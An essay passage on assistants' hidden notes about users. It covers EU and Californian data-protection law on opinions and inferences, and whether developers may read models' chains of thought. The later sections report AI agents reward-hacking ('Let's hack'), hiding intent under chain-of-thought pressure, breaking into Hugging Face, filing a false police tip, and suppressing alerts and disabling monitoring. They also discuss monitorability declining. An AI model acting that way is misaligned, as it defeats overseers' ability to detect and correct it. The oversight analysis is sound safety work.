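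How people find out what a note says about them also matters. One Finnish patient was hurt by a remark about their weight and wished the doctor had said it aloud instead of only writing it down. A therapist can prepare a client for a difficult note by raising the subject first.

Closing psychiatric patients' records altogether to protect them would be a mistake. Simola and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with mental health conditions were more likely than other patients to report some benefits of reading their records. Patients with serious conditions, for instance, were more likely to say that it encouraged them to take their medication. The patients most likely to be hurt by reading their records may therefore also benefit the most. None of this research directly tests what would happen if therapists shared their separate psychotherapy notes with patients, and those notes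 could be blunter than anything in an ordinary record.

### Did doctors become less frank?

The OpenNotes trial gives some support to the fear that writers are less candid when the people they describe can read their notes. At one site, more than a third of the doctors said they had changed the content of their notes, though those changes may have been improvements. The trial measured patients' use of the website, their messages and survey answers, so it can't show whether doctors left out anything important or whether any omissions harmed patients.

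Advice to clinicians gives a better idea of which changes are harmless. *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* recommends replacing "denies" and "claims" with words such as "reports", and avoiding labels such as "noncompliant". In one of its examples, the clinician writes that a man misses his insulin on most days because he can't refrigerate it at work. This is more polite than calling him noncompliant, and the next doctor can see what to fix.

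The wine note could be improved in the same way. A doctor who expected the patient to read it might write: "Reports wine most evenings since the separation. Amount not discussed; ask before prescribing sleeping pills." This version drops the accusation, keeps the medical concern, and reflects more accurately how little the doctor knows.

Rewording doesn't solve every case. A doctor may have good evidence that a patient is hiding how much they drink, but leave it out of the notes to avoid an argument. In *Preparing Patients and Clinicians for Open Notes in Mental Health*, some of the experts consulted thought clinicians would need explicit instructions not to omit important information out of fear of the patient's reaction. Their concern was reasonable, since another doctor who didn't know of the suspicion could prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs. Researchers could measure how often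 doctors omit such information by recording consultations before and after a clinic opens its notes to patients, and having independent doctors look for relevant facts missing from the notes.

Therapists in the US can put a tactful version in the patient's record and a blunter one in their private notes. The primary care doctors in the OpenNotes trial generally could not, because the exception for private notes covers only mental health professionals. Eight of the 113 doctors who began the trial left before it ended, and the other 105 practised for a year with their patients reading their notes.

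## Examiners' comments and preachers' notes in European data-protection law

The US exemptions for therapists' and teachers' notes depend on who wrote a note and who else can open it. European law starts from the rights of the person the note describes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, that person, the *data subject*, has a *right of access* to their data. The *controller*, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, must answer requests for access.

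A user in Dublin could therefore ask OpenAI for everything it has recorded about them, whereas in a chat with ChatGPT they would have to guess which details to ask about. Whether OpenAI would have to include a note such as "Probably drinks more than they say" depends on whether an opinion counts as the data of the person it describes, of whoever formed it, or of both. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has considered this in cases about an exam, residence permits, door-to-door preaching and a failed bank.

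### The examiner's comments

In autumn 2009, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam in finance and management accounting for the fourth time. He challenged the result without success, then asked the institute that set the exam for all the personal data it held about him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, arguing that it contained no personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed and declined to investigate, under a rule for frivolous or vexatious complaints. Nowak lost in three Irish courts before the Supreme Court allowed his appeal and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether an exam script could be personal data.

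In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that Nowak's answers in an accountancy exam and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. The legal definition covers "any information" relating to a person, which the court read to include opinions and assessments as well as facts. Information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The examiner's comments met all three tests because they assessed Nowak's performance, were written to record that assessment, and could affect his chances of entering the profession. It didn't matter whether the examiner knew whose script it was, because the institute that set the exam could match the candidate number to a name.

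The Commissioner and the Irish government had objected that treating the comments as personal data would give candidates rights to see and correct their scripts. The judges replied that this was no reason to exclude the comments, since candidates would then lose every other protection too. For instance, the institute would have no data-protection duty to store the comments securely, and a candidate couldn't use data-protection law to object if it published them.

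The judges added that the comments were the examiner's personal data too, because the same information can relate to several people.

### The case officer's analysis

The CJEU had been less generous three years earlier, in *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014). Three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits wanted to read the "minute" in their files, an internal document in which a case officer explains the reasons for a decision. The minute lists the applicant's details and statements and ends with a legal analysis of a few sentences to several pages, which may discuss whether those statements are credible.

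The judges held that the facts about the applicant were personal data, even where they appeared inside the legal analysis, but that the analysis itself was not. At most, it was information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. The judges also reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have mistakes corrected, which an applicant can't do with a legal analysis. Someone who wants to see the authority's reasoning needs a right of access to government documents, which data-protection law doesn't provide.

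The two rulings are hard to reconcile, because an examiner and a case officer both apply a standard to an individual, and either can change that individual's life. The judges in Nowak's case cited the Dutch ruling as a contrast and did not overrule it. The best explanation is probably that a legal analysis is right or wrong as law, while an examiner's comment assesses a person. That explanation fits "This applicant does not qualify as a refugee" better than "This applicant's story is not credible", which also assesses a person.

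The Dutch case also provides some evidence about candour. Until July 2009 the immigration minister gave applicants their own minutes on request. The minister ended this policy because the requests took too much time, applicants often misunderstood the analysis, and officers were recording fewer of their internal discussions. But these reasons were the minister's own justification for refusing requests, and the judgment gives no figures to support them.

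### The preachers' memory aids

Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes about the strangers they visited, to help them remember earlier conversations on return visits. The people described didn't know about the notes, which could include their names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. In 2013 Finland's Data Protection Board prohibited the religious community from collecting such data unless it followed data-protection law. The community replied that these were informal personal notes, and that it didn't require anyone to take them and never saw them.

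European data-protection law exempts "purely personal or household activity", so people can write about their friends in a diary without having to answer access requests. In *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the CJEU held that the exemption did not cover notes Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, even though freedom of religion protected the preaching. The preaching extended beyond their private lives to people outside their faith, and they passed some of the data to their congregations, which kept lists of people who wanted no more visits.

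Handwritten notes fall under the law only if they belong to a filing system. The judges defined this broadly, to include notes in which the preachers could easily find a particular person's details, even without lists or index cards. Computer records don't have to belong to a filing system to be covered.

The ruling on responsibility matters most for AI. The judges concluded that the community could be a joint controller with its preachers, even without access to their notes. It organised and encouraged the preaching, divided up the areas to visit, and benefited from notes that helped spread its faith. The judges left the Finnish court to verify these facts.

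### The shareholders' opinions

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over the rescue of Spain's Banco Popular and wrote down or converted the investments of its shareholders and some creditors. It later invited them to comment on whether it owed them compensation. The SRB passed 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, replacing each commenter's name with a random code that only the SRB could match to a person. Several participants complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

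In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the SRB argued that nobody had shown that the comments related to their authors. The CJEU disagreed, holding that a personal opinion, as "an expression of a person's thinking", is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it. The regulator therefore did not also need to analyse the comments' purpose or effect.

The judges were more favourable to the SRB on the codes. Coded comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it can't realistically identify who wrote them, though they remain personal data for the SRB. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls the result a "Pyrrhic victory" for the regulator, which had argued that such data are always personal. But the SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, because that duty depends on whether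 the SRB itself could identify them. By the same reasoning, Luka should tell its European users that it sends their Replika conversations to outside companies, even if those companies can't identify anyone.

The table compares the rulings with the note about the wine. The last row applies the rulings to a question the CJEU has not decided.

| Text | Data of the person described? | Data of the author? |
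|---|---|---|
| Examiner's comments | Yes | Yes |
| Case officer's legal analysis | No, apart from the facts in it | Not decided |
| Preachers' notes | Yes | Not decided |
| Shareholders' comments | Not decided | Yes |
| ChatGPT's note about the wine | Very probably | No, because no person formed the opinion |

### Is the wine note personal data?

Suppose the user in Dublin has a ChatGPT profile containing the three sentences, stored on OpenAI's servers under their account. "Mentions wine most evenings since the separation" is plainly personal data. "Probably drinks more than they say" is an assessment of the user, meant to influence how ChatGPT answers them. It therefore passes the test the CJEU applied to the examiner's comments.

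The examiner's comments are a closer precedent for the sentence than the Dutch case officer's analysis. OpenAI could reply that the sentence is internal analysis, like the officer's, and the two are somewhat alike, since both may judge whether somebody is telling the truth. But ChatGPT isn't applying the law to anyone, and the user knows how much they drink and can say if the guess is wrong.

"Avoid suggesting bars" is the least certain of the three to count as personal data, because it is an instruction. But its purpose and effect are to treat this user differently, and either is enough to meet the definition. If instructions fell outside the definition, a company could avoid the law by rewriting its opinions as commands, for example by changing "Probably an alcoholic" to "Respond as if to an alcoholic."

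If OpenAI could identify the former partner, the part of the note about the separation would be the partner's personal data too, and the partner could ask for it. OpenAI usually won't know who the partner is, and the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect more information just to find out.

### Who has to answer the request?

OpenAI is the controller, because it decides that ChatGPT will keep a profile and what the profile is for. For users in most of Europe, the controller is its Irish subsidiary. Choosing the profile's wording doesn't make ChatGPT a controller, since under the GDPR, only people, companies, public authorities and similar bodies can be controllers.

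The answer is less obvious for Claude's journal, because Vincent never receives the files. Under the ruling on the preachers, a developer can be responsible even without access. But the religious community organised the preaching for its own purposes, while Vincent published a free tool and has no part in what people do with it. The user, or an employer who has the journal installed at work, is more likely to be the controller of the files.

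A company that ran a store of notes its own staff couldn't open would be in a weaker position than Vincent. If it designed the store, kept it on its servers and used it to make its assistant more attractive, it could be responsible for notes it can't read. It would then owe users a copy of the notes that it couldn't make without the users' help.

### A diary exemption for humans only

A friend could write the same three sentences in a diary and owe the user nothing under the GDPR. OpenAI can't rely on this household exemption, which is available only to a "natural person" (a human being), and running ChatGPT is a business. The intimacy of the conversation makes no difference, because the CJEU has explained that the exemption depends on what the person processing the data is doing, not on the situation of the person described. Replika's record is legally a company's file about a customer,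 even if Luka calls it a diary.

A user who runs Vincent's journal for a hobby project probably falls within the household exemption, although the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. If the same user installs the journal at work, and Claude writes under `user_context` that a colleague is short-tempered, the exemption no longer applies. The colleague could ask the employer for the entry, and the employer could not refuse just because Claude had been told nobody would ever see it.

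### Is a guess about drinking health data?

The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing data about health unless the person has given explicit consent or another listed exception applies. The CJEU interprets this category broadly. In *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it held that an order for medicines can be health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct.

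The guess about the user's drinking therefore stays in the category despite the word "probably", and would stay there even if it were wrong. It suggests a possible alcohol problem, and one of its main uses would be in conversations about health. The first sentence is less clearly health data on its own. If every mention of wine were health data, a supermarket would need explicit consent to keep its receipts. But here it is the evidence for a suspicion about health, so the two sentences are hard to treat separately.

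If the note contains health data, OpenAI probably needs the user's explicit consent to keep it. Turning on memory to get better recipes may not count as consent to storing guesses about the user's drinking. Anthropic's rule that Claude must leave health out of its memory until the user opts in is closer to what the GDPR requires, though a user might agree to have their allergies remembered without agreeing to the storage of a suspicion that they lie about alcohol. The user may therefore be entitled to have the note removed as well as to read it.

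### What OpenAI would have to hand over

OpenAI would normally have one month to reply. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, it would have to confirm that it holds data about the user and provide a copy. It would also have to explain what it uses the data for, who receives them, how long it plans to keep them and, if they didn't come from the user, where they came from.

The user's memory summary, "Enjoys cooking and wine. Recently separated", would not be enough to answer an access request. Even in the Dutch case, where applicants had no right to the document itself, the CJEU required a "full summary" of all the personal data, clear enough for them to check. In a 2023 case about the Austrian credit agency CRIF, the court held that a copy under the GDPR must faithfully reproduce all the data, including extracts from documents or whole documents where necessary. OpenAI could keep a short summary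 on the settings page, but its reply to an access request would have to include the guess.

### The rights and freedoms of others

The most promising ground for refusal is Article 15(4), under which the right to a copy must not "adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". Those others include the examiner, because exam comments are also the examiner's personal data. An institute might, for example, black out the examiner's name if candidates had threatened its staff.

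ChatGPT has no such protection. The GDPR protects the personal data of natural persons, and ChatGPT isn't one. It also isn't a legal person, the status that lets a company own property and go to court, so it has no other rights to weigh against the user's. Even if the model had added "Please don't show this to the user", OpenAI's duty would be the same. The note also doesn't express the opinion of anyone at OpenAI, because no employee formed one about this user.

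OpenAI, by contrast, can have trade secrets. The GDPR's preamble lists them, along with software copyright, among the rights of others, but adds that they do not justify refusing all information. In February 2025 the CJEU decided a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Under that approach, OpenAI might be able to withhold the instructions for its background process but would have a much weaker case for withholding the note itself.

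A company might instead argue that disclosure would make the notes less useful. The Dutch minister made a similar argument when refusing one applicant a copy, saying that access could discourage case officers from writing down relevant considerations. A district court rejected the argument. A higher Dutch court then asked the CJEU whether the undisturbed exchange of views inside an authority counts among the rights of others. The CJEU didn't answer because it had already decided that the analysis was not personal data.

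The question may therefore still be open for human authors. The argument is weaker for an assistant, because OpenAI can test whether its system omits important information when users can read the notes, and change the system if it does. A minister has much less control over what case officers are willing to write down.

### Correcting an opinion

The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but it isn't obvious what makes an opinion inaccurate. The CJEU said accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. Nowak could not use the right to correct his wrong answers, because the purpose of his exam script was to record what he knew at the time. He could complain if the institute had mixed up his script with another candidate's, lost part of it, or recorded comments that didn't reflect what the examiner thought.

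Some mistakes in ChatGPT's notes are of this kind. If the user's sister borrowed the account to plan a series of dinners, the note "Mentions wine most evenings" may describe her rather than the user. OpenAI should correct it, just as the institute should correct a mixed-up script.

The guess about hidden drinking is different. The note is meant to help ChatGPT give suitable advice, and for that purpose it is accurate only if the user really does drink more than they say. OpenAI could argue that the note needs no correction because it accurately records what its system inferred. But the examiner's opinion mattered because the institute had appointed them to give one, and nobody has appointed ChatGPT to assess the user's honesty.

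The user still can't easily prove that it is false. The GDPR offers several remedies that don't depend on settling the matter:

- The user can add a statement to incomplete data, such as "I cook with most of the wine."
- While OpenAI checks a disputed note, the user can demand that it restrict its use of the note.
- The user can ask OpenAI to delete the note if it has no legal basis for keeping it or no longer needs it.

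An added statement would help little if ChatGPT had learned to discount what the user says about alcohol. It would be better to change the guess to "Amount not known", which is all the evidence supports. Deletion also becomes easier to justify with time. The CJEU said that an institute generally has no reason to keep identifiable exam scripts once nobody can challenge the result. A suspicion from the months after a separation similarly loses its value.

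In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could block some answers about the person but could not correct the date inside the model. A note in a user's profile is at least technically simple to correct, because it is ordinary text that OpenAI can edit or delete, but the complaint concerned ChatGPT's answers, not its memory. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka €5 million over its companion app Replika, mainly because Luka lacked a legal basis for processing users' data, gave unclear privacy information and had no age checks. Neither case decided whether users can obtain an assistant's hidden inferences.

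### A right to reasonable inferences

Even if the user receives the note, the GDPR gives them little help in arguing that ChatGPT should never have drawn the conclusion. Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that European law protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions companies draw from it, and they take the Dutch ruling as a sign of how little control people have over assessments of them.

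Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which are invasive or could damage someone's reputation, and are either hard to verify or used for important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

1. The data are an acceptable basis for the inference.
2. The inference is relevant to the company's purpose and acceptable for it.
3. The data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

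People could then challenge an inference that they considered unreasonable.

The note "Probably drinks more than they say" would be hard to justify at every step. The user mentioned the wine while asking for recipes, which is a poor basis for suspecting dishonesty. The suspicion could be relevant to a question about sleeping pills, but hardly to a request for a place to take a friend. OpenAI would also have to show how often such guesses are right, and it can't do that without knowing how much a sample of users actually drink.

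Companies could object that an assistant draws thousands of small conclusions and can't justify each one in advance. Limiting the requirement to high-risk inferences answers much of this objection, since a guess that someone likes pelicans would need no justification. But a company can't always tell in advance which inferences are high-risk. A note about drinking may have no effect for months and then affect advice about a divorce settlement. It would be simpler to decide by subject and require a justification for any guess about health, honesty or addiction.

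The right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose is not current law. Unlike the right of access, it would put the burden on the company before the user knew there was anything to complain about.

### California's rule on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer. The law lists the kinds of inference it covers, including those about a person's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour and attitudes. An assistant's guess about someone's drinking fits this description well.

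The state's attorney general confirmed in a 2022 opinion that consumers can ask for inferences that a business generated internally. A business may protect its trade secrets, such as the algorithm behind an inference, but it can't withhold the inference merely by saying that it comes from a secret method. The rule covers only inferences used to create a profile, so it wouldn't apply to a business that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel.

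Since 2023, Californians have also been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate information. The right to delete is narrower, because it covers information collected from the consumer, and the business produced the guess itself. A user in Los Angeles may therefore have a clearer right than a user in Dublin to see the note "Probably drinks more than they say", but a weaker right to have it deleted.

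### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package's aim as cutting businesses' compliance costs. One amendment would write the approach of the SRB ruling into the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company that can't realistically identify the person. This would make little difference to the wine note, because OpenAI knows whose account the note belongs to.

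Another amendment the Commission wants could matter more. It would let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. People often have mixed purposes. The user with the wine note might want both to correct it and to find out whether it could come up in a custody dispute. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study predicting that the package will weaken workers' rights, and notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights.

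The governments of the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for coded data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Critics are more worried about what the text would let AI companies do. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it would protect trade secrets and open up personal data for AI training, and noyb's *AI* describes "massive loopholes". Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The governments still have to negotiate the final text with Parliament, so the present rules on access continue to apply.

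### Legal rights and moral interests

The GDPR largely settles that the user may demand a copy of the note about the wine and that ChatGPT can't object. But legislators wrote it to protect human beings and never considered whether anything else might have an interest in being left alone, so it doesn't settle whether an AI ought to have privacy. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead either, yet many people would think it wrong to publish a dead friend's diary. Claude's lack of legal rights therefore isn't evidence that it loses nothing when someone reads its journal.

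Lawmakers could one day decide that some AI systems have an interest in privacy, and give them the same standing as the examiner in Nowak's case. That might protect an entry in which Claude described only its own experience. It would do less for a note about the user, because the CJEU held that Nowak's right of access extended to the examiner's comments even though the examiner was a human with an undoubted interest in privacy and the comments were also the examiner's personal data.

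## Reasoning hidden from users but read by the developer

European law gives users a claim to the notes in their ChatGPT profile. But the model may write a suspicion about a user's drinking in its chain of thought and use it in an answer without saving it to memory. The developer can read this remark, which is hidden from the user. OpenAI adopted this arrangement in September 2024 with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

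OpenAI gave its reasons in the announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A written chain of thought lets the company look for signs of trouble, such as a model manipulating its user.
2. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI shouldn't train it to keep the text polite or in line with company policy.
3. Text written that freely may contain things the company doesn't want to put in front of users.
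4. OpenAI therefore keeps the text to itself and shows users a summary.

OpenAI also gave competition and user experience as reasons for hiding the text, and it admitted that doing so had disadvantages. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the policy researchers Davies and Bearman (2026) accept that developers have legitimate reasons to be reluctant to share the text, because rivals could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out.

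Neither of those reasons applies to "Probably drinks more than they say", which would teach a rival almost nothing and endangers nobody except perhaps the user. The third step of OpenAI's argument does apply, since a company would rather not show a customer such a sentence. But OpenAI doesn't treat all raw reasoning as unfit to be seen. It has released models that anyone can download and run, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software should return these models' reasoning in full.

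### What users see now

When OpenAI and Anthropic run a model themselves, they still give programmers at most a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic also warns that several recent Claude models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Google offers optional "thought summaries" for Gemini and lets the maker of each app decide whether users see them. It also tells programmers they can view "the full thinking process" in its testing tools, but doesn't specify whether that means the raw text.

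A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor way for users to find out what the model wrote about them. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary could do that and still leave out a passing suspicion about the user's wine drinking if the question was about pasta. Users can't see the original reasoning, so they can't check what the summary omits.

If OpenAI stores the raw reasoning under a user's account, the ruling on Nowak's exam suggests that any assessment of the user in it is personal data. The company could argue trade secrecy more convincingly than it could for a three-sentence note in a profile, because thousands of pages of reasoning would help a rival in a way that such a note wouldn't. It could still hand over only the remarks about the user.

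### Why the reasoning mentions the user

A model can't answer well without working out what the person wants, even when the question is simple. The Decoder, a technology news site, shows the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 guessing at the user's motives while reasoning about the sum 2+2: "Maybe it's a trick question?" OpenAI's sample summary for a question about the capital of France mentions giving the user what they are looking for "without any extra fluff".

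More personal questions lead to more personal guesses, and even an unflattering guess can lead to good advice. Suppose the user with the wine note asks whether a sleeping pill is safe. The model might write that the user has mentioned wine with dinner several times, that people often understate how much they drink, and that the answer should therefore start with the warning about alcohol.

A developer can reasonably require strong evidence before its assistant saves a note about a user's addiction, because the note will influence conversations for months. The same requirement would be harmful in the chain of thought, where the model has to consider possibilities it will mostly reject. A doctor deciding what to ask also considers several diagnoses that never appear in the patient's record.

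*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a study of 12 models, uses a test called Memory Advice to check whether reasoning reveals the influence of stored notes. The model has information about a user that can affect its recommendations, and a second model reads the chain of thought, but not the answer, and tries to identify the influence. In the earlier example, ChatGPT suggested a cinema and two cafés because of the note "Avoid suggesting bars". The user couldn't have detected this from the answer, but somebody who read the reasoning might have.

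### The developer's claim to read

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before release. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Written reasoning helps with all three because it can reveal why a model did something.

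In research on a model of the same class as o1, OpenAI found that models often state plainly in their chain of thought that they intend to cheat on a task (one wrote "Let's hack"), and that a second model reading this text could flag such cases effectively. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this kind of monitoring could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) more cautiously recommends investing in the method alongside others, because it misses some misbehaviour and could easily stop working.

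The incidents of 2026 made the argument less theoretical. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring of chains of thought would probably have caught the agents if it had been running at the time. The incident shows that a developer's access to the reasoning protects people only if the developer uses it. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) list other cases, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. To find out whether the agents thought the police department was part of an exercise, an investigator would naturally look at their reasoning.

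Monitoring can also protect the user. A companion app's model might reason that a user is lonely and that agreeing with everything they say will keep them talking. The user would see only a warm reply, so they would depend on someone else to read the reasoning.

A store of notes that the developer can't read would remove this protection for some of the model's reasoning as well as for the notes. To use a note, the model has to bring it into the conversation, where it can reappear in the chain of thought. A developer that had promised not to read the store would then have to stop reading the reasoning whenever the model used the store, and would miss much of what it most needs to see.

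Models can already think in private, because not everything they compute appears as text, but this unwritten thinking doesn't carry over to a new conversation by itself. A permanent store that no one can inspect would let a model keep a mistaken belief or a bad intention for months, and act on it in sessions whose own reasoning looked harmless. This is a strong reason not to give an AI such a store, even if it has an interest in privacy of the kind discussed in connection with Claude's journal.

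### Reasoning is becoming less informative

Reading the chain of thought reveals less than it did when OpenAI made its decision. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these changes came faster than they had expected. UK AISI also concludes that no other method can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

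Developers also report that their models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder. OpenAI told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that the company didn't intend this.

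Competition could lead companies to use models that write no reasoning for developers to read. Davies and Bearman describe research models that reason in internal states instead of text, and point out that companies may have an incentive to adopt such designs because they could be more efficient and more capable. Nobody has confirmed that a leading model works this way.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented earlier models' limited control as reassuring, and Astra has since become substantially better at controlling its chain of thought. Better control doesn't necessarily mean that a model hides anything, because, as Davies and Bearman point out, it would still have to choose to use the ability. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between control and monitorability also varied with the kind of control and the test.

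This decline makes new hiding places more dangerous, because a developer that learns less from the reasoning needs its other evidence more. But it also weakens the developer's case for reading the reasoning, since an intrusion that once caught most misbehaviour is harder to justify if it now catches little. Davies and Bearman want companies to publish how much better a monitor performs with the chain of thought than without it. They write that if the difference becomes small, the priority of preserving the text should be reconsidered. The same figure would also measure what users get in return when a company reads a model's thoughts about them.

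### Reading the model means reading the user

A developer that reads an assistant's chain of thought also reads what the assistant has inferred about the user's private life. For example, a conversation log might show that a user asked about wine, a separation and a sleeping pill. In its reasoning, the assistant may connect the three and draw a conclusion that the user never stated and might deny. An employee who reads the reasoning sees that suspicion first, perhaps without seeing that the user wanted the wine for recipes.

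The reasoning may also be wrong about the user or the model. Davies and Bearman explain that a chain of thought can be a plausible justification for an answer the model had already reached. A sentence about a user's drinking might give the real reason for a stern warning, or it might be a justification added to a warning the model gives everyone. A reviewer who took the sentence at face value could misjudge both the user and the system.

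Few users have a realistic chance to object. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants were fairly comfortable with an AI platform using inferences to improve their conversations, but the researchers didn't ask them about employees reading those inferences in a safety review. That is a different use, and under contextual integrity it needs its own justification. Preventing serious harm can justify it, but that justification doesn't cover reading them for curiosity, product research or advertising.

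### What punishment teaches

Using the reasoning in training can also make it less revealing. In the same research on cheating, OpenAI found that models can learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave if training strongly supervises the chain of thought. Training scores a model's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a suspicious sentence lowers the score, the model can raise it equally by behaving better or by leaving the sentence out.

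The wine case shows how a well-meaning company could cause this. Suppose staff at OpenAI notice that ChatGPT often writes in its reasoning that users are understating how much they drink. They find these accusations offensive and train the model to stop writing them. The remarks disappear, but ChatGPT may still treat the same users as liars and answer them sternly, and nobody at the company can now see why.

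This is an argument against punishing what the model writes, not against reading it, though reading it tends to lead to punishing it. Showing users the raw reasoning would increase the temptation to punish, because users would complain about insulting remarks and the company would want to remove them, so OpenAI's decision to hide the text has some merit. Showing users a list of saved notes mostly avoids this risk. A note must be written down to affect later conversations, so a model that learns not to write it can't use it later. The model could still draw the same conclusion again from the recipes, so correcting the notes has to be combined with checking the advice.

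### Limits on the developer's access

A developer doesn't have to choose between reading everything and reading nothing. Several restrictions are possible, and each deals with a different problem.

| Restriction | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads everything; a person reads only after an alert | Most users' conversations from human eyes | Missed cases and false alarms |
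| The developer reads the text but doesn't train on it | The honesty of the reasoning | A slower and less direct way to correct the model |
| The system logs every time an employee opens the text | Users from curious or careless staff | Delay, and another sensitive record to protect |
| Outside evaluators test the model with invented users | Real users' privacy, and the public from a company's biased self-assessment | Possible leaks, and less realistic tests |

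With automated reading, a second model checks the chain of thought and flags worrying cases. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. How much privacy this leaves users depends on how often the monitor flags harmless conversations. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the monitor catches all 10 but also flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones. Reviewers would open about 1,010 conversations a day, and 99% of them would be harmless. The developer could limit the loss of privacy by showing reviewers only the passage that caused the alert, with the user's name removed, and requiring them to request the rest and give a reason.

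The list of things that trigger an alert matters just as much. It should include planning an attack but not "probably drinks more than they say", or the safety system would become a register of people's weaknesses. The monitor can also miss things it should flag. Davies and Bearman note that biased reasoning can mislead it even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and that testers have found gaps in what such systems cover. Some philosophers would add that users lose privacy as soon as software understands the text, even if no person reads it, but few users would consider that as bad as a stranger reading about their separation.

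If the developer reads the reasoning but doesn't train on it, the text doesn't affect the scores that shape the model. Reviewers who find unfair suspicion in the reasoning can look for its effects in the answers and train on those instead. This takes longer than deleting the offensive sentences, and the company has to tolerate text that would embarrass it if published. If the rule against training also covers users' own words, it keeps their confidences out of future models, but it doesn't stop employees from reading them.

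It is hard to keep the reasoning fully separate from training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways that reasoning can become less informative, including pressure from monitors and accidental leaks of the chain of thought into grading. It also lists training aimed only at the answer, which can change the reasoning because the same model writes both. Companies would need to test for these effects instead of relying on their intention to avoid them. Davies and Bearman propose publishing scores for how faithful the reasoning is before and after the later stages of training.

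Logging works mainly by deterring employees from misusing their access, for example to look up a former partner. The system records who opened a passage, when and why, and someone outside that employee's team checks the records. The log does little good if nobody reads it. It would be more useful if users could see the entries about themselves, such as "A reviewer read part of this conversation on 3 March after a safety alert." The developer could delay the notice where it might warn someone who was planning violence. The developer would also have to prevent its models from accessing the log, because OpenAI has reported a case in which agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

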